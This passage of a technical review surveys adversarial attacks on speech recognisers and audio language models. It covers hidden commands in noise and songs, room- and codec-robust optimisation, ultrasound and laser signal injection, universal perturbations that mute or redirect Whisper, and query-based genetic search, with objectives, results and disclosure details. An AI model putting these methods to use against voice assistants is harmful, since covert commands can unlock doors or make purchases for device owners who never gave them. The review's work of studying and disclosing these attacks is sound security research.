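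In the stronger version, as described in *Can You Hear Me Now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2022), the attacker breaks the command into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and uses Sphinx's parameters to calculate the most typical features of each. A gradient search then finds a waveform with those features. The attacker also keeps every phoneme as short as possible, which distorts the sound further. The resulting audio contains everything Sphinx uses to identify words but lacks much of what people rely on. Carlini and his colleagues asked people to transcribe the clips and reported that 0% understood them and that listeners "believed our audio was not speech".

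Lepori and Firestone suspected that transcription was too hard a test. People often know more about what they have heard than they can put into words, and psychologists get at this knowledge by having them choose between set answers. Lepori and Firestone made new clips with the original code and ran five experiments with 100 different participants each, of whom about three-quarters passed the attention and sound checks. A separate test, run afterwards, confirmed that people could not transcribe such clips. Listeners who heard each clip once got 0.6% right, against 97% for undistorted versions. In the five experiments, guessing would give 50% in every task:

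| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Decide which of two clips contains English, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, for clips played once before the choices appeared | 69.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

Reversing a clip preserves its length and frequencies but changes how the sound starts and fades. Listeners could have used that difference in the first two tasks without hearing any words. In the third, they heard a garbled version of "it is no use crying over spilled" and chose between "milk" and the ending of some other phrase, so they had to make out at least one word that pointed to the right ending. The fourth task ruled out the possibility that seeing "milk" on the screen had helped them hear the rest.

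Lepori and Firestone consider the sums close to a test of complete understanding, because mishearing one word should make the answer nearly impossible to work out. They checked that participants had not simply heard "plus" or "minus" and chosen the likelier answer. On trials where that strategy would have led to the wrong choice, 67.8% of answers were correct. But participants could often answer without hearing the operation. Someone who hears only "six" and "two" and has to choose between 4 and 7 will pick 4, since neither adding nor subtracting gives 7. The experiment shows that people understood the numbers, but they may not have understood the whole sentence.

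These scores are well above chance but far from fluent comprehension. If listeners either understood a clip or guessed at random, those who scored 67.6% understood about 35% of the clips. They also had advantages over a bystander. The instructions told them that a robot had hidden English messages in the recordings, and in most tasks they could replay a clip.

Even so, the results undermine the claim that such commands sound like meaningless noise. A phone owner who hears "911" in a garble, or merely realises that the noise is speech, has a reason to check the phone. Transcription tests miss this partial understanding. Lepori and Firestone tested only one type of attack, and note that commands hidden inside ordinary speech seem much harder to decipher.

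Another version of the attack in *Hidden Voice Commands*, which distorts a real recording of the command and does not need the recogniser's parameters, is even worse at hiding the command from people. In *KENKU*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) told listeners to expect distorted speech, played them such clips, and asked them to write down the words. After one play 59.8% could do so, and after two plays 80.4%.

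### Commands inside songs

*CommanderSong* (Yuan and colleagues, 2018) put commands into popular songs to attack Kaldi without a suspicious burst of noise. Kaldi's network estimates which of many small units of speech each short stretch of sound contains. The attack alters a song until those estimates match the ones a spoken command would produce, and Kaldi then outputs the command. According to Qin and colleagues, the attack worked through loudspeakers, but only with a substantial change to the music. Zheng and colleagues add that its success over the air depended heavily on the equipment and the room.

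People may notice something wrong with a song without making out the hidden command. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, surveyed 25 listeners for each of six recordings that worked when played through a loudspeaker. They told the listeners what to listen for, played each recording three times and offered a list of possible phrases. For five of the six recordings, only one or two people chose the right phrase. But 32% noticed something abnormal even in one of the less suspicious recordings, and one listener thought there were birds in the background.

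Attackers are poor judges of their own recordings because they know which words to expect. *Disappeared Command* (2022) makes this point and uses only ten volunteers as listeners instead. None recognised the hidden commands, but three could tell that the sound contained a message. After the attackers added music chosen by a search algorithm to cover the commands, none noticed a message.

### Success and stealth against commercial recognisers

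Commercial recognisers make hiding harder because attackers cannot compute gradients through them. According to *Hearing Without Noticing?* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), attackers usually need large perturbations to fool a robust commercial system, and these make the audio noisy or garbled, or leave the command audible. NI-Occam, Zheng and colleagues' attack on voice assistants, had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 9.65 dB. Relative to the carrier, its perturbations had roughly a thousand times the energy of those Olivier and Raj used against English-only versions of Whisper when they had all its parameters.

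Xu and colleagues argue that earlier attacks were easy to notice. They report that only 10.78% of users found NI-Occam's recordings normal, and that 46% of participants in the *KENKU* study could identify the hidden commands.

The first figure is right. It is the average of Zheng and colleagues' results for five voice assistants, from a test with 37 volunteers. But most of the other answers were "noise", and after two plays volunteers recognised more than half of the command only about 9% of the time.

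The second figure is misleading in this context. Wu and colleagues built two kinds of attack, and the 46% comes from commands that sound like noise and have no music around them. When they put commands into songs, which is what Xu and colleagues do, only 3.2% of listeners recognised the command after two plays. Their study also included unaltered songs and two earlier attacks, one of them Devil's Whisper:

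| Recording | Listening test by | Normal | Noise | Talking | Command recognised after two plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered songs | Wu and colleagues | 83.2% | 15.4% | 1.4% | – |
| Devil's Whisper | Wu and colleagues | 13.8% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| NI-Occam | Zheng and colleagues | 10.8% | 60.1% | 29.1% | 8.7% |
| NI-Occam | Wu and colleagues | 18.8% | 75.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| *KENKU*, commands in songs | Wu and colleagues | 44.0% | 39.6% | 16.4% | 3.2% |

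Listeners reported talking in 29.1% of answers in one test of NI-Occam and 5.4% in the other, so small differences between attacks in separate studies mean little. Within Wu and colleagues' study, *KENKU* was both the most successful attack and the least noticeable. It fooled five commercial transcription services every time, compared with 70% of the time for Devil's Whisper and 24% for NI-Occam. A louder perturbation generally makes a given attack more reliable but easier to hear, while a better method can make an attack both more reliable and harder to hear.

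Xu and colleagues try to hide the command by choosing music to suit it. Dense electronic music covers more than soft piano, so their software searches for a passage whose masking thresholds best cover the command's frequencies. Their loss function also penalises sharp irregularities in the perturbation, on the theory that people notice sudden peaks and ignore smooth noise. They call their search the first algorithm for selecting a music carrier, although *Disappeared Command* had already described a search for music to cover its commands.

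*Hearing Without Noticing?* reports a 100% success rate for its attack against five commercial transcription services, and also through a loudspeaker against Gemini, Alexa and the Chinese assistant Doubao. In its listening study with 200 participants, 55.6% took the recordings played over the air for benign audio. Only 10.37% detected speech, compared with more than 43% for an earlier attack.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the 55.6% "could not distinguish" their recordings from benign music, but a rating can't show that. Qin and colleagues' listeners rarely heard noise in a masked recording on its own, yet usually picked out the original when they heard both. Only 83.2% of Wu and colleagues' listeners found unaltered songs normal, so a recording with no audible changes would also score below 100% on such a rating. Even compared with that 83.2%, a substantial share of Xu and colleagues'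 participants noticed that something was wrong with the music.

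## Sending the attack through speakers, rooms, codecs and microphones

A recording that fools a recogniser as a file usually fails when played aloud, because the sound changes before it reaches the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's recordings failed in this way.

Playback changes a waveform at every stage. A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others. The sound reaches the microphone directly and then as echoes off the walls, ceiling and furniture, which arrive later and are usually weaker. Background noise mixes with it. The microphone's frequency response is also uneven, and software may compress the recording before the recogniser processes it.

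Ordinary speech survives speakers, rooms, codecs and microphones because the differences between its sounds are large and last for tens of milliseconds. A perturbation tuned to exact samples is more fragile. Suppose it contains a 4,000 Hz tone, which has a wavelength of about 8.6 centimetres in air. An echo that travels 4.3 centimetres further than the direct sound arrives half a cycle late and partly cancels the tone, while one that travels 8.6 centimetres further strengthens it. Moving the microphone by a few centimetres can therefore weaken one part of the perturbation and strengthen another, which upsets the balance the attack depends on.

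### Optimising over many simulated rooms

A room impulse response describes what one room does to sound between a particular loudspeaker position and a particular microphone position. It is the recording the microphone would make of a single, instantaneous click: a spike for the direct sound, followed by a fading train of echoes. Each sample of a longer recording acts like a click of its own size, so the microphone picks up the sum of all their echoes:

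$$x_h(n)=\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} h(k)\,x(n-k)$$

Here *x* is the sound played, *h* is the room impulse response and *M* is its length in samples. This operation is convolution, written *x* ∗ *h*. Every recorded sample is a weighted sum of up to *M* played samples, so a change the attacker makes to one played sample spreads over thousands of recorded ones.

An attacker who knew *h* exactly could include it in the search, but *h* changes with the furniture, the people in the room and the position of the device. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) describes two early attempts that avoided this problem. Yakura and Sakuma needed physical access to the room while they computed their recordings, and Szurley and Kolter tested theirs only in a chamber built to absorb echoes.

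The general remedy comes from research on images. Athalye and colleagues had made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from almost every angle, by optimising its surface over many simulated views. The equivalent for sound is to optimise the average result over many simulated rooms:

$$x'=\arg\max_{\tilde x}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim H_\theta}\big[P(t\mid \tilde x * h)\big]$$

The attacker looks for the recording x′ that gives the target sentence *t* the highest average probability when *h* varies over a distribution of rooms, H<sub>θ</sub>. Suppose one candidate produces the target with probability 0.9 in one room out of ten and 0.1 in the other nine, an average of 0.18. A candidate that has a probability of 0.5 in all ten rooms is much better, even though it is worse in that one room.

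Schönherr and colleagues applied this to Kaldi, with full access to its parameters. Their simulator describes a box-shaped room with ten numbers: its three dimensions, the coordinates of the loudspeaker and the microphone, and the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. The rooms ranged from 2 to 15 metres in length and width, with reverberation times of up to one second. The software could not average over every possible room, so it drew a new one at random after every ten steps of the search. Ten seconds of audio took about 80 minutes to compute.

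*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* uses eight room responses at once and keeps the recording that works in most of them. It also shifts the start of each copy by a random amount, because an attacker in another part of the room cannot control where in the recording a frame begins.

### Results over the air

For the main test of *IMPERIO*, Schönherr and colleagues used a laboratory of about 8 by 7 metres with adjustable echo, and placed the loudspeaker about 3 metres from the microphone. They made 20 recordings for each condition and played each five times, leaving out a few that were too distorted to play. A recording succeeded only if Kaldi transcribed every word of the target correctly. The table gives the share of target words that Kaldi got wrong and the number of successes. At 16,000 samples a second, the shorter simulated response covers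 0.03 seconds of echo and the longer covers about half a second.

| Reverberation time of the laboratory | Simulating 0.03 s of echo | Simulating 0.5 s of echo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2% wrong, 5 of 20 succeeded | 33.3% wrong, 2 of 20 succeeded |
| 0.51 s | 68.9% wrong, 1 of 20 succeeded | 42.0% wrong, 2 of 20 succeeded |
| 0.65 s | 91.6% wrong, none succeeded | 68.7% wrong, 2 of 20 succeeded |

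Simulating longer echoes made Kaldi recognize more of the target words, especially in the most reverberant setting, but required louder perturbations. The signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over short segments, fell from 7.6 dB to 3.2 dB, where the carrier has only about twice the energy of the perturbation. When Schönherr and colleagues also applied masking thresholds, the noise decreased somewhat, but Kaldi got 60% to 70% of the target words wrong even in the least reverberant setting, and at most two recordings in 20 succeeded.

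The same method had some success in rooms the attackers had not modelled. When the loudspeaker had a clear path to the microphone, two of 20 recordings succeeded in a lecture room, one in a meeting room and one in an office. When the direct path was blocked, the only success was in the office, with the loudspeaker outside the room and the door open.

Schönherr and colleagues conclude that an attack is more likely to succeed if it ignores the details of the target room. Their word error rates support this. With speech as the carrier, Kaldi got 42.2% of the target words wrong for the general attack and 65.0% for one tailored to the laboratory. But across speech, music and birdsong, each version fully succeeded in six of 60 recordings. Tailoring the attack to the room did not help, but these counts show no clear advantage for the general attack either.

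They also argue that low success rates matter little, since an attacker can compute a batch of recordings and needs only one that works. This is fair as long as a recording that works in the attacker's tests also works in the victim's room. Later attacks, such as Xu and colleagues' commands in music, seem to depend less on luck.

### Surviving compression

Many recordings reach a model without passing through the air, but few arrive unaltered. Most have been through a codec, a program that shrinks audio for storage or transmission and rebuilds it at the other end. Messaging apps re-encode voice notes with a codec called Opus, and streaming services convert uploads to formats such as MP3 and AAC. An attacker who keeps the perturbation below the masking threshold puts it among the sounds that most codecs discard.

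Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, describe an attack called CodecAttack that searches for its perturbation inside a codec. They used EnCodec, a codec made of neural networks. Its encoder turns a waveform into a compact internal description, the latent representation, with 128 numbers for each short frame. Its decoder turns those numbers back into sound. CodecAttack changes the numbers instead of the samples:

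$$\min_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f(D(E(x)+\delta)),\,t\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

Here *E* is the encoder, *D* the decoder, *f* the audio language model under attack and ℓ the penalty for failing to produce the target text *t*. The bound ε applies to changes in the latent numbers, so it does not directly limit the loudness of the output. The output is an ordinary audio file, and the victim doesn't need to use EnCodec.

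The search also accounts for later compression of the file. For much of the search, the software passes the candidate recording through the Opus codec at a random bitrate from 16 to 128 kilobits per second (kbps), for the same reason that *IMPERIO* draws random rooms. Opus rounds numbers in ways that have no useful gradient, so the software runs the real codec to get the model's output, then calculates the gradient as if the codec had changed nothing.

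Roh and colleagues compared this with an attack that altered the waveform directly. That attack was also trained through Opus and had the same signal-to-noise ratio, about 5.8 dB. Both attacks targeted Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model, and used 50 spoken banking requests as carriers. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the target text word for word.

| Codec and bitrate | Latent perturbation | Waveform perturbation |
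|---|---|---|
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% |
| AAC-LC, 64 or 128 kbps | 2% | 0% |

Neither attack was trained on MP3 or AAC-LC, a common version of AAC. Roh and colleagues trace the difference to the frequencies that each attack uses. EnCodec's decoder turns changes in any of the 128 numbers mostly into sound around 1,800 to 2,500 Hz, and hardly ever into sound above 4,000 Hz. The latent perturbations had 88.4% of their energy below 4,000 Hz, compared with 70.1% for the waveform perturbations. Codecs use most of their bits for the lower frequencies. Within any one frequency band, Opus preserved the two kinds about equally well, so the latent perturbation survives because more of its energy is at lower frequencies.

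Part of the gap could come from the waveform attack being weak even before compression. Its success rate stayed between 22% and 26% on Opus from 64 to 192 kbps, although Opus discards much less at 192 kbps. If compression were the main obstacle, the success rate should have risen with the bitrate.

Another test by Roh and colleagues suggests that robustness to codecs depends on both where the attacker makes the changes and how the search works, although they attribute it only to the first. When they left Opus out of the search, a latent attack on music succeeded every time on uncompressed files but never at 32 kbps or below. When they included Opus, its success rate at those bitrates rose to as much as 60%.

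AAC-LC compression stopped the attack on Qwen2-Audio almost completely. Roh and colleagues attribute this to the codec's masking model, which removes sound in the range that EnCodec's decoder favours. But 54% to 66% of similar attacks on another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, still worked after AAC-LC compression. Anyone relying on compression for protection would need to know how well a particular codec stops attacks on a particular model.

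At 5.8 dB, a perturbation has about a quarter of the carrier's energy, so the change is substantial, though the speech remains intelligible. The attacker needs full access to the target model, and a perturbation made for one of the three models tested did not work on the others. The banking scenario involves a phone call, but the tests covered Opus, MP3 and AAC-LC, not G.711, a standard telephone codec. None of the recordings passed through a loudspeaker.

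### Speech carried on ultrasound

Other attacks target the microphone instead of the model. They make the microphone produce the electrical signal of a spoken command even though nobody nearby has heard one. The recogniser then transcribes that signal correctly, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. Retraining the recogniser to resist adversarial examples would not address the cause.

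An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the pressure of the sound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model a real one, with its amplifier, by adding a term proportional to the square of the input:

$$s_{out}(t)=A\,s_{in}(t)+B\,s_{in}^2(t)$$

The squared term creates frequencies that were not in the sound. Take two tones that people cannot hear, at 25 and 26 kilohertz (kHz, thousands of hertz), and write *a* = 2π · 25,000*t* and *b* = 2π · 26,000*t*:

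$$s_{in}=\cos a+\cos b$$

$$s_{in}^2=\cos^2 a+\cos^2 b+2\cos a\cos b$$

$$s_{in}^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2a+\tfrac12\cos 2b+\cos(a+b)+\cos(b-a)$$

The last line contains a constant, tones at 50, 52 and 51 kHz, and a tone at 26 − 25 = 1 kHz. A filter after the microphone removes everything above about 20 kHz, including the two original tones, but the 1 kHz tone passes through just as a real 1 kHz sound would.

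Speech works the same way. The attacker shifts the whole command up into the ultrasonic range and plays it with a steady ultrasonic tone, and the squared term brings each speech frequency back down. The squared term also mixes the speech frequencies with one another, which adds some distortion. On a standard measure of how much speech features differ, the word "Hey" scored 7.6 against the original after Zhang and colleagues sent it on ultrasound, and 3.1 after an ordinary phone played it. Speech recognition usually still works at values below 8.

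Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models running seven speech recognition systems, in an office with about 55 dB of background noise. They made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, switched phones to airplane mode and entered a destination in an Audi's navigation system. The ultrasound was 125 dB SPL at 10 centimetres from the loudspeaker, intense enough to raise health questions.

The range varied greatly between devices. With laboratory equipment, commands worked from 175 centimetres on an iPhone 4s and 165 centimetres on an Amazon Echo, but from only 18 centimetres on an iPhone 7 Plus and 4 on an iPhone 6s. An iPhone 6 Plus responded to the wake phrase from 2 centimetres but never recognised a command. Background noise also affected recognition, and an Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% of the time in street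 noise. A portable transmitter built around a phone had a range of 27 centimetres.

*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports a somewhat longer range. Its attack succeeded in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

Increasing the range is difficult because loudspeakers also have a squared term. At high power, the loudspeaker itself turns some of the ultrasound back into speech, and people in the room can hear the command. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers reduced this leakage by dividing the signal among 61 loudspeakers, which raised the range to 7.6 metres in the open. Windows and other barriers shorten the range.

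*Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege* (2024) surveys other uses of the same effect. Some attackers have sent commands through solid material instead of air to make them harder to notice. Other researchers have used ultrasound to protect conversations by adding noise to nearby microphones' recordings that the people talking cannot hear. In one version, the noise depends on a secret key, and a person with the key can recover the speech.

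### Using the victim's own loudspeaker

DolphinAttack requires someone to bring an ultrasonic loudspeaker close to the target. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) removed that requirement by playing the command through a loudspeaker the victim already owns. The sound comes from an app, website or video, so the attacker can be anywhere.

Consumer loudspeakers produce little above 22 kHz, because the usual sampling rate of 44,100 samples a second allows nothing higher. Xia and colleagues count sounds above 16 kHz as inaudible, which leaves them a band 6 kHz wide. DolphinAttack's method places a copy of the speech on each side of the steady tone. That would need about twice the width and spill part of the signal into the audible range, so NUIT uses only one copy.

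In one form of the attack, a phone's loudspeaker plays commands to the assistant on the same phone. Most assistants turn the loudspeaker down after they detect the wake phrase, to pick up the user's voice better, so the rest of the command has to fit into the brief interval before the volume drops. In the other form, one device, such as a computer, plays commands to another nearby. Xia and colleagues give a maximum distance of 4.6 metres for this form. They put the range of the 61-loudspeaker attack at almost 12 metres, but here the sound only has to travel between two devices in the victim's home.

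A spoken reply such as "your door is open" could still reveal the attack. Siri's replies have a separate volume setting from music and videos, so an attacker can silence them while the attack continues. On Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana, replies and media share one setting, so turning it down on the device playing the attack would silence the attack too.

Whether NUIT is inaudible depends on the listener. Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them. Compression could disrupt attacks delivered through online video, since codecs discard high frequencies first at low bitrates.

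The iPhone 6 Plus resisted this attack too. Xia and colleagues traced this to a low-gain amplifier, which makes the squared term small. They advise against copying the design because it also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice. Every other phone maker faces the same trade-off, which helps explain why an effect published in 2017 was still exploitable six years later.

### Commands carried by light

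Microphones can also respond to light. Sugawara and colleagues varied the brightness of a laser beam to match the waveform of a spoken command and aimed the beam at the opening of a device's microphone. The microphone produced the corresponding electrical signal, and the voice assistant carried out the command.

To find out why, they opened a microphone of the type common in phones and smart speakers, which has a thin membrane and a small chip side by side. They got the strongest signal by aiming the laser at the chip. Covering the chip with opaque resin stopped that signal, which suggests the photoelectric effect, in which light generates a current in a semiconductor. But the laser still produced a signal when aimed at the membrane, and they suspect the light makes the membrane vibrate.

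The tests covered 17 smart speakers, phones and other devices, and an attack counted as successful only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. The tests used a 5-milliwatt laser, as powerful as a legal laser pointer, and a 60-milliwatt laser, which can injure eyes.

| Device | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|
| Google Home | at least 110 m | at least 50 m |
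| Amazon Echo Plus, first generation | at least 110 m | at least 50 m |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 70 m | at least 50 m |
| Amazon Echo Dot, third generation | not tested | at least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini | not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | not tested | 10 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | not tested | 5 m |

The entries marked "at least" were limited by the length of the corridors, which was 110 metres for the weaker laser and 50 metres for the stronger one. Sugawara and colleagues did not run the low-power range test on devices that had needed more than 5 milliwatts at close range.

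In a more realistic trial, the researchers aimed a 5-milliwatt laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill, 75 metres away. The command worked through a closed, double-glazed window, even though wind shook the beam. They ran this trial at night for safety, but had run the corridor tests under normal office lighting.

The laser attack requires a direct view of the device and careful aim, so it is much harder to use against a phone that someone is carrying. Thick fabric over the microphone may block the light, and an owner may see the spot, notice the device's indicator lights or hear its reply. An attacker can easily suppress some of these clues, for example by first turning the volume down. An invisible infrared laser also worked, but Sugawara and colleagues tested it only at 30 centimetres because of the danger to eyes.

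The effect of a successful command depends on the products connected to the assistant. Sugawara and colleagues opened a garage door without a PIN. An August smart lock required a PIN but allowed unlimited wrong guesses. They could also unlock a Ford car and start its engine, but the engine stopped when they tried to shift out of park. Phones checked whose voice spoke the wake phrase but accepted the rest of the command in any voice.

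Before publishing, the researchers informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, August, Ford, Tesla and a microphone manufacturer, and agreed with them on a disclosure date of 4 November 2019. They stayed in contact with the companies' security teams but describe no fixes. Their proposed countermeasures include a barrier that blocks light but lets sound through, and software that compares the signals from a device's microphones, since a narrow beam hits only one of them.

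These tests covered products from 2019 and earlier, so they do not show which current devices a laser can command. An update could make an existing device compare the signals from its microphones or ask for a PIN, but the chips inside would remain sensitive to light.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

Sounds have triggered commands on strangers' devices outside the laboratory, but the known cases involved ordinary speech. In June 2014, an actor in a Microsoft television advertisement spoke a command to an Xbox, and viewers' consoles responded. In January 2017, a news programme covered a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa. When the presenter Jim Patton repeated what the child had said, his words triggered orders for dollhouses on viewers' devices.

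Everyone in those rooms could hear the words. The broadcasts worked because the devices did not distinguish a person in the room from a voice on television. Sugawara and colleagues later tested smart speakers and found that they still accepted commands in any voice by default. With voice recognition on, Google and Amazon speakers refused purchases by strangers but still let them unlock doors.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone using ultrasound, a laser or an adversarial recording to command an unsuspecting person's device. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. A covert command can leave a record in the command log of the device's account, where Sugawara and colleagues checked some of their attacks, but it looks like an ordinary request. An owner who found "open the garage door" in the log might assume that a relative or the television had triggered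 it.

Criminals may also have had little reason to use ultrasound or lasers. Someone close enough to use ultrasound on an Echo could usually just speak to it, and when nobody is home, a loud recording played through an open window might work as well as a laser.

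## One sound for any recording, and attacks without access to the model

Carlini and Wagner had the whole recording before they computed a perturbation, and they could read every parameter of the recogniser. Few real attackers have these advantages. Someone who wants to disrupt a live call does not know what the callers will say next, and someone attacking a commercial transcription service usually sees only the text it returns.

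### One perturbation for many recordings

A perturbation computed for one recording rarely works on another. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) computed five perturbations, each meant to make a recogniser output nothing for one recording. When they added these to other recordings, the attack worked on an average of 0.7% of clearly read test clips and 2.7% of harder ones.

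A universal perturbation is one added sound that works on many different recordings. To find one, the attacker lowers the recogniser's loss for the target text, as in a white-box attack on a single clip, but sums it over a whole collection of recordings:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\ell\big(T(\delta,x),\,t\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|<\epsilon$$

Here 𝒟 is the collection, *t* is the target text and ε limits the peak of the perturbation. *T* combines the two sounds, either by mixing δ into the speech or by playing it just before the speech starts. Changes that help with only one recording tend to cancel out in the sum, while changes that help with most of them build up. The attacker does the slow computation once and can then add the result to future speech.

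An untargeted version came first, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* by Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019). They went through 5,000 recordings one at a time, trying to make the number of changed characters in each transcript exceed half its length. Whenever the current perturbation fell short, they added a small change that would reach this threshold, then clipped the result to the loudness limit. The finished sound lasted about nine seconds, and its peak was on average 32 dB below that of the speech. It succeeded against DeepSpeech on 89% of recordings not used in the search.

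Lu and colleagues tried the harder task of making a recogniser output the same chosen text for any recording. They tested four-second sounds on three recogniser designs and set the loudness limit so high that it hardly constrained the search. The ranges below cover two sets of test recordings.

| Design | Target | Success when mixed into the speech | Success when played before the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
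| Attention | no text | 99.4–99.7% | 99.4–99.5% |
| Attention | "thank you" | 98.7–99.5% | 99.9% |
| Transducer | no text | 14.7–19.0% | 41.2–47.4% |
| Transducer | "thank you" | 1.9–2.8% | 35.7–37.8% |
| CTC | no text | 3.3–4.8% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CTC | "thank you" | 0% | at most 0.1% |

The differences come from how each design turns sound into text. An attention decoder selects which parts of the sound to use for each piece of text. The attacked decoder used only the first few frames, wrote the target and stopped. A CTC model, such as DeepSpeech, assigns a symbol to every frame, so a sound at the start cannot easily erase words several seconds later. A transducer also works through the sound in order, but it keeps a memory of what it has written so far. Lu and colleagues suspect that a sound played first puts this memory into a bad state, which would explain why the attack worked about equally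 well on short and long recordings.

The CTC model resisted only the targeted attack. When Lu and colleagues tried the untargeted method from Neekhara and colleagues on all three designs, the CTC model had the highest word error rate, at over 100%.

Longer target phrases were also harder to produce. The attention model transcribed about 70% of recordings as "to be or not to be", but adding "that is the question" to the target cut this to about 2%. The perturbations contained sounds resembling the target's words, so they worked partly as distorted speech.

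### Muting Whisper

Whisper has an attention decoder too, and its vocabulary includes markers that don't represent spoken sounds. One sets the language, another sets the task, and a third ends the text. The decoder chooses the end marker the same way it chooses any other piece of text, then stops. If it chooses that marker first, the transcript is empty.

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a sound that makes this happen whatever speech follows:

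$$\max_{\delta}\;\prod_{j}P\big(y_1=\text{end marker}\;\big|\;\delta\oplus x_j\big)$$

Here *y*₁ is the first piece of text after the opening markers, and δ ⊕ *x*<sub>j</sub> is the added sound followed by recording *j*. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples. Raina and colleagues computed a separate one for each of eight versions of Whisper and tested it on 2,939 audiobook clips:

| Size | Parameters | Muted, English-only version | Muted, multilingual version | Computing time on one graphics card |
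|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 99.7% | 99.6% | 0.45 hours |
| Base | 74 million | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.92 hours |
| Small | 244 million | 98.6% | 98.7% | 2.6 hours |
| Medium | 769 million | 99.5% | 97.8% | 8.4 hours |

Larger models took longer to attack but were hardly any safer. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The sounds also muted at least 92% of recordings of talks, television programmes and volunteers reading sentences, even though the search for them had used only audiobooks.

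The end marker is a weak point because an attacker can mute Whisper by controlling only the first piece of the transcript, whereas producing a chosen sentence requires getting every piece right. The attack mostly failed to mute long recordings, though it still removed many of the words. It was also less reliable when Whisper was translating. The sound for the multilingual medium model muted only 10.5% of French recordings and 50.7% of German ones.

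The added sound's energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, so Raina and colleagues expect it to sound like a short burst of static. Someone could use it to get hate speech past moderation software that relies on transcripts, or to keep a private recording from automatic transcription.

### Switching Whisper's task

The marker that sets the task is open to a similar attack. The operator's software supplies this marker, and an outsider who controls only the sound cannot change it. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) looked for a sound that would make the medium-sized model translate foreign speech into English when the marker was set to transcribe. They first had Whisper translate each recording into English, then searched for the sound that made those translations most probable in transcription mode.

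A 0.64-second sound with its peak limited to 0.02 switched about 43% of French recordings to English. Raising the limit to 0.2 increased this to 62%. With a limit of 2.0 and a length of 5.12 seconds, the sound switched 98% of French recordings and at least 95% of German, Russian and Korean ones. But this last version can hardly count as hidden, because the loudest sample an audio file can hold on the usual scale is 1.

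The attack either worked completely or failed completely on a given recording. Under the strongest attack, French translations scored about as well as Whisper's normal ones, while those for the other languages scored worse. For Russian, 167 of the attacked translations contained the invented opening "however, it is clear that", compared with one normal translation.

An attack of this kind can only trigger something the model can already do. Raina and Gales left out the smaller versions of Whisper because they translate poorly. Audio language models can do many more tasks, so an attacker has more to choose from.

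### Searching by queries

These universal sounds work on speech the attacker has never heard, but computing them requires the model's parameters. An attacker without the parameters can still submit a recording, look at the answer, change the recording and try again.

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, did this to a small classifier that sorts one-second clips into ten command words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop". Their search is a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

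1. Make a set of copies of the clip and add random noise to some samples in each.
2. Submit every copy and score it by the probability that the classifier gives to the target word.
3. Choose pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores, and mix the samples of each pair into a new copy.
4. Occasionally add a little more noise to the new copies, then go back to step 2.

The search stops when the classifier outputs the target or after 500 rounds. The noise alters only the lower eight of each sample's 16 bits, so it changes the sample by less than 1% of the largest possible value.

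Alzantot and colleagues tried to turn each of 500 clips into each of the nine other words and succeeded in 87% of attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds. They then asked 23 people to label successful clips. Of the 1,500 labels, 89% were the original word, 0.6% were the target and 9.4% were something else. They report no comparable test with unaltered clips, so some of the 9.4% may be ordinary mishearing.

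Alzantot and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm partly because they believed that nobody could efficiently compute gradients through a recogniser's features. Carlini and Wagner did so the same month. The genetic search still has the advantage of working without the model's parameters, but it needs many queries and the probability of the target word, even while the classifier answers with a different word. Alzantot and colleagues do not give a query count, but with only 20 copies in the set, 500 rounds would take 10,000 queries to change one word.

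Whole sentences are much harder to search for. A service that returns only text gives the attacker no score to improve. Devil's Whisper instead used its queries to train a substitute model, whose parameters the attacker could use.

### Transfer between recognisers

Attacks through a substitute depend on transfer, the success of an attack built on one model against another. Untargeted attacks transfer to some extent. Neekhara and colleagues computed their universal perturbations on DeepSpeech and then tried them on a recogniser with a different design, based on WaveNet:

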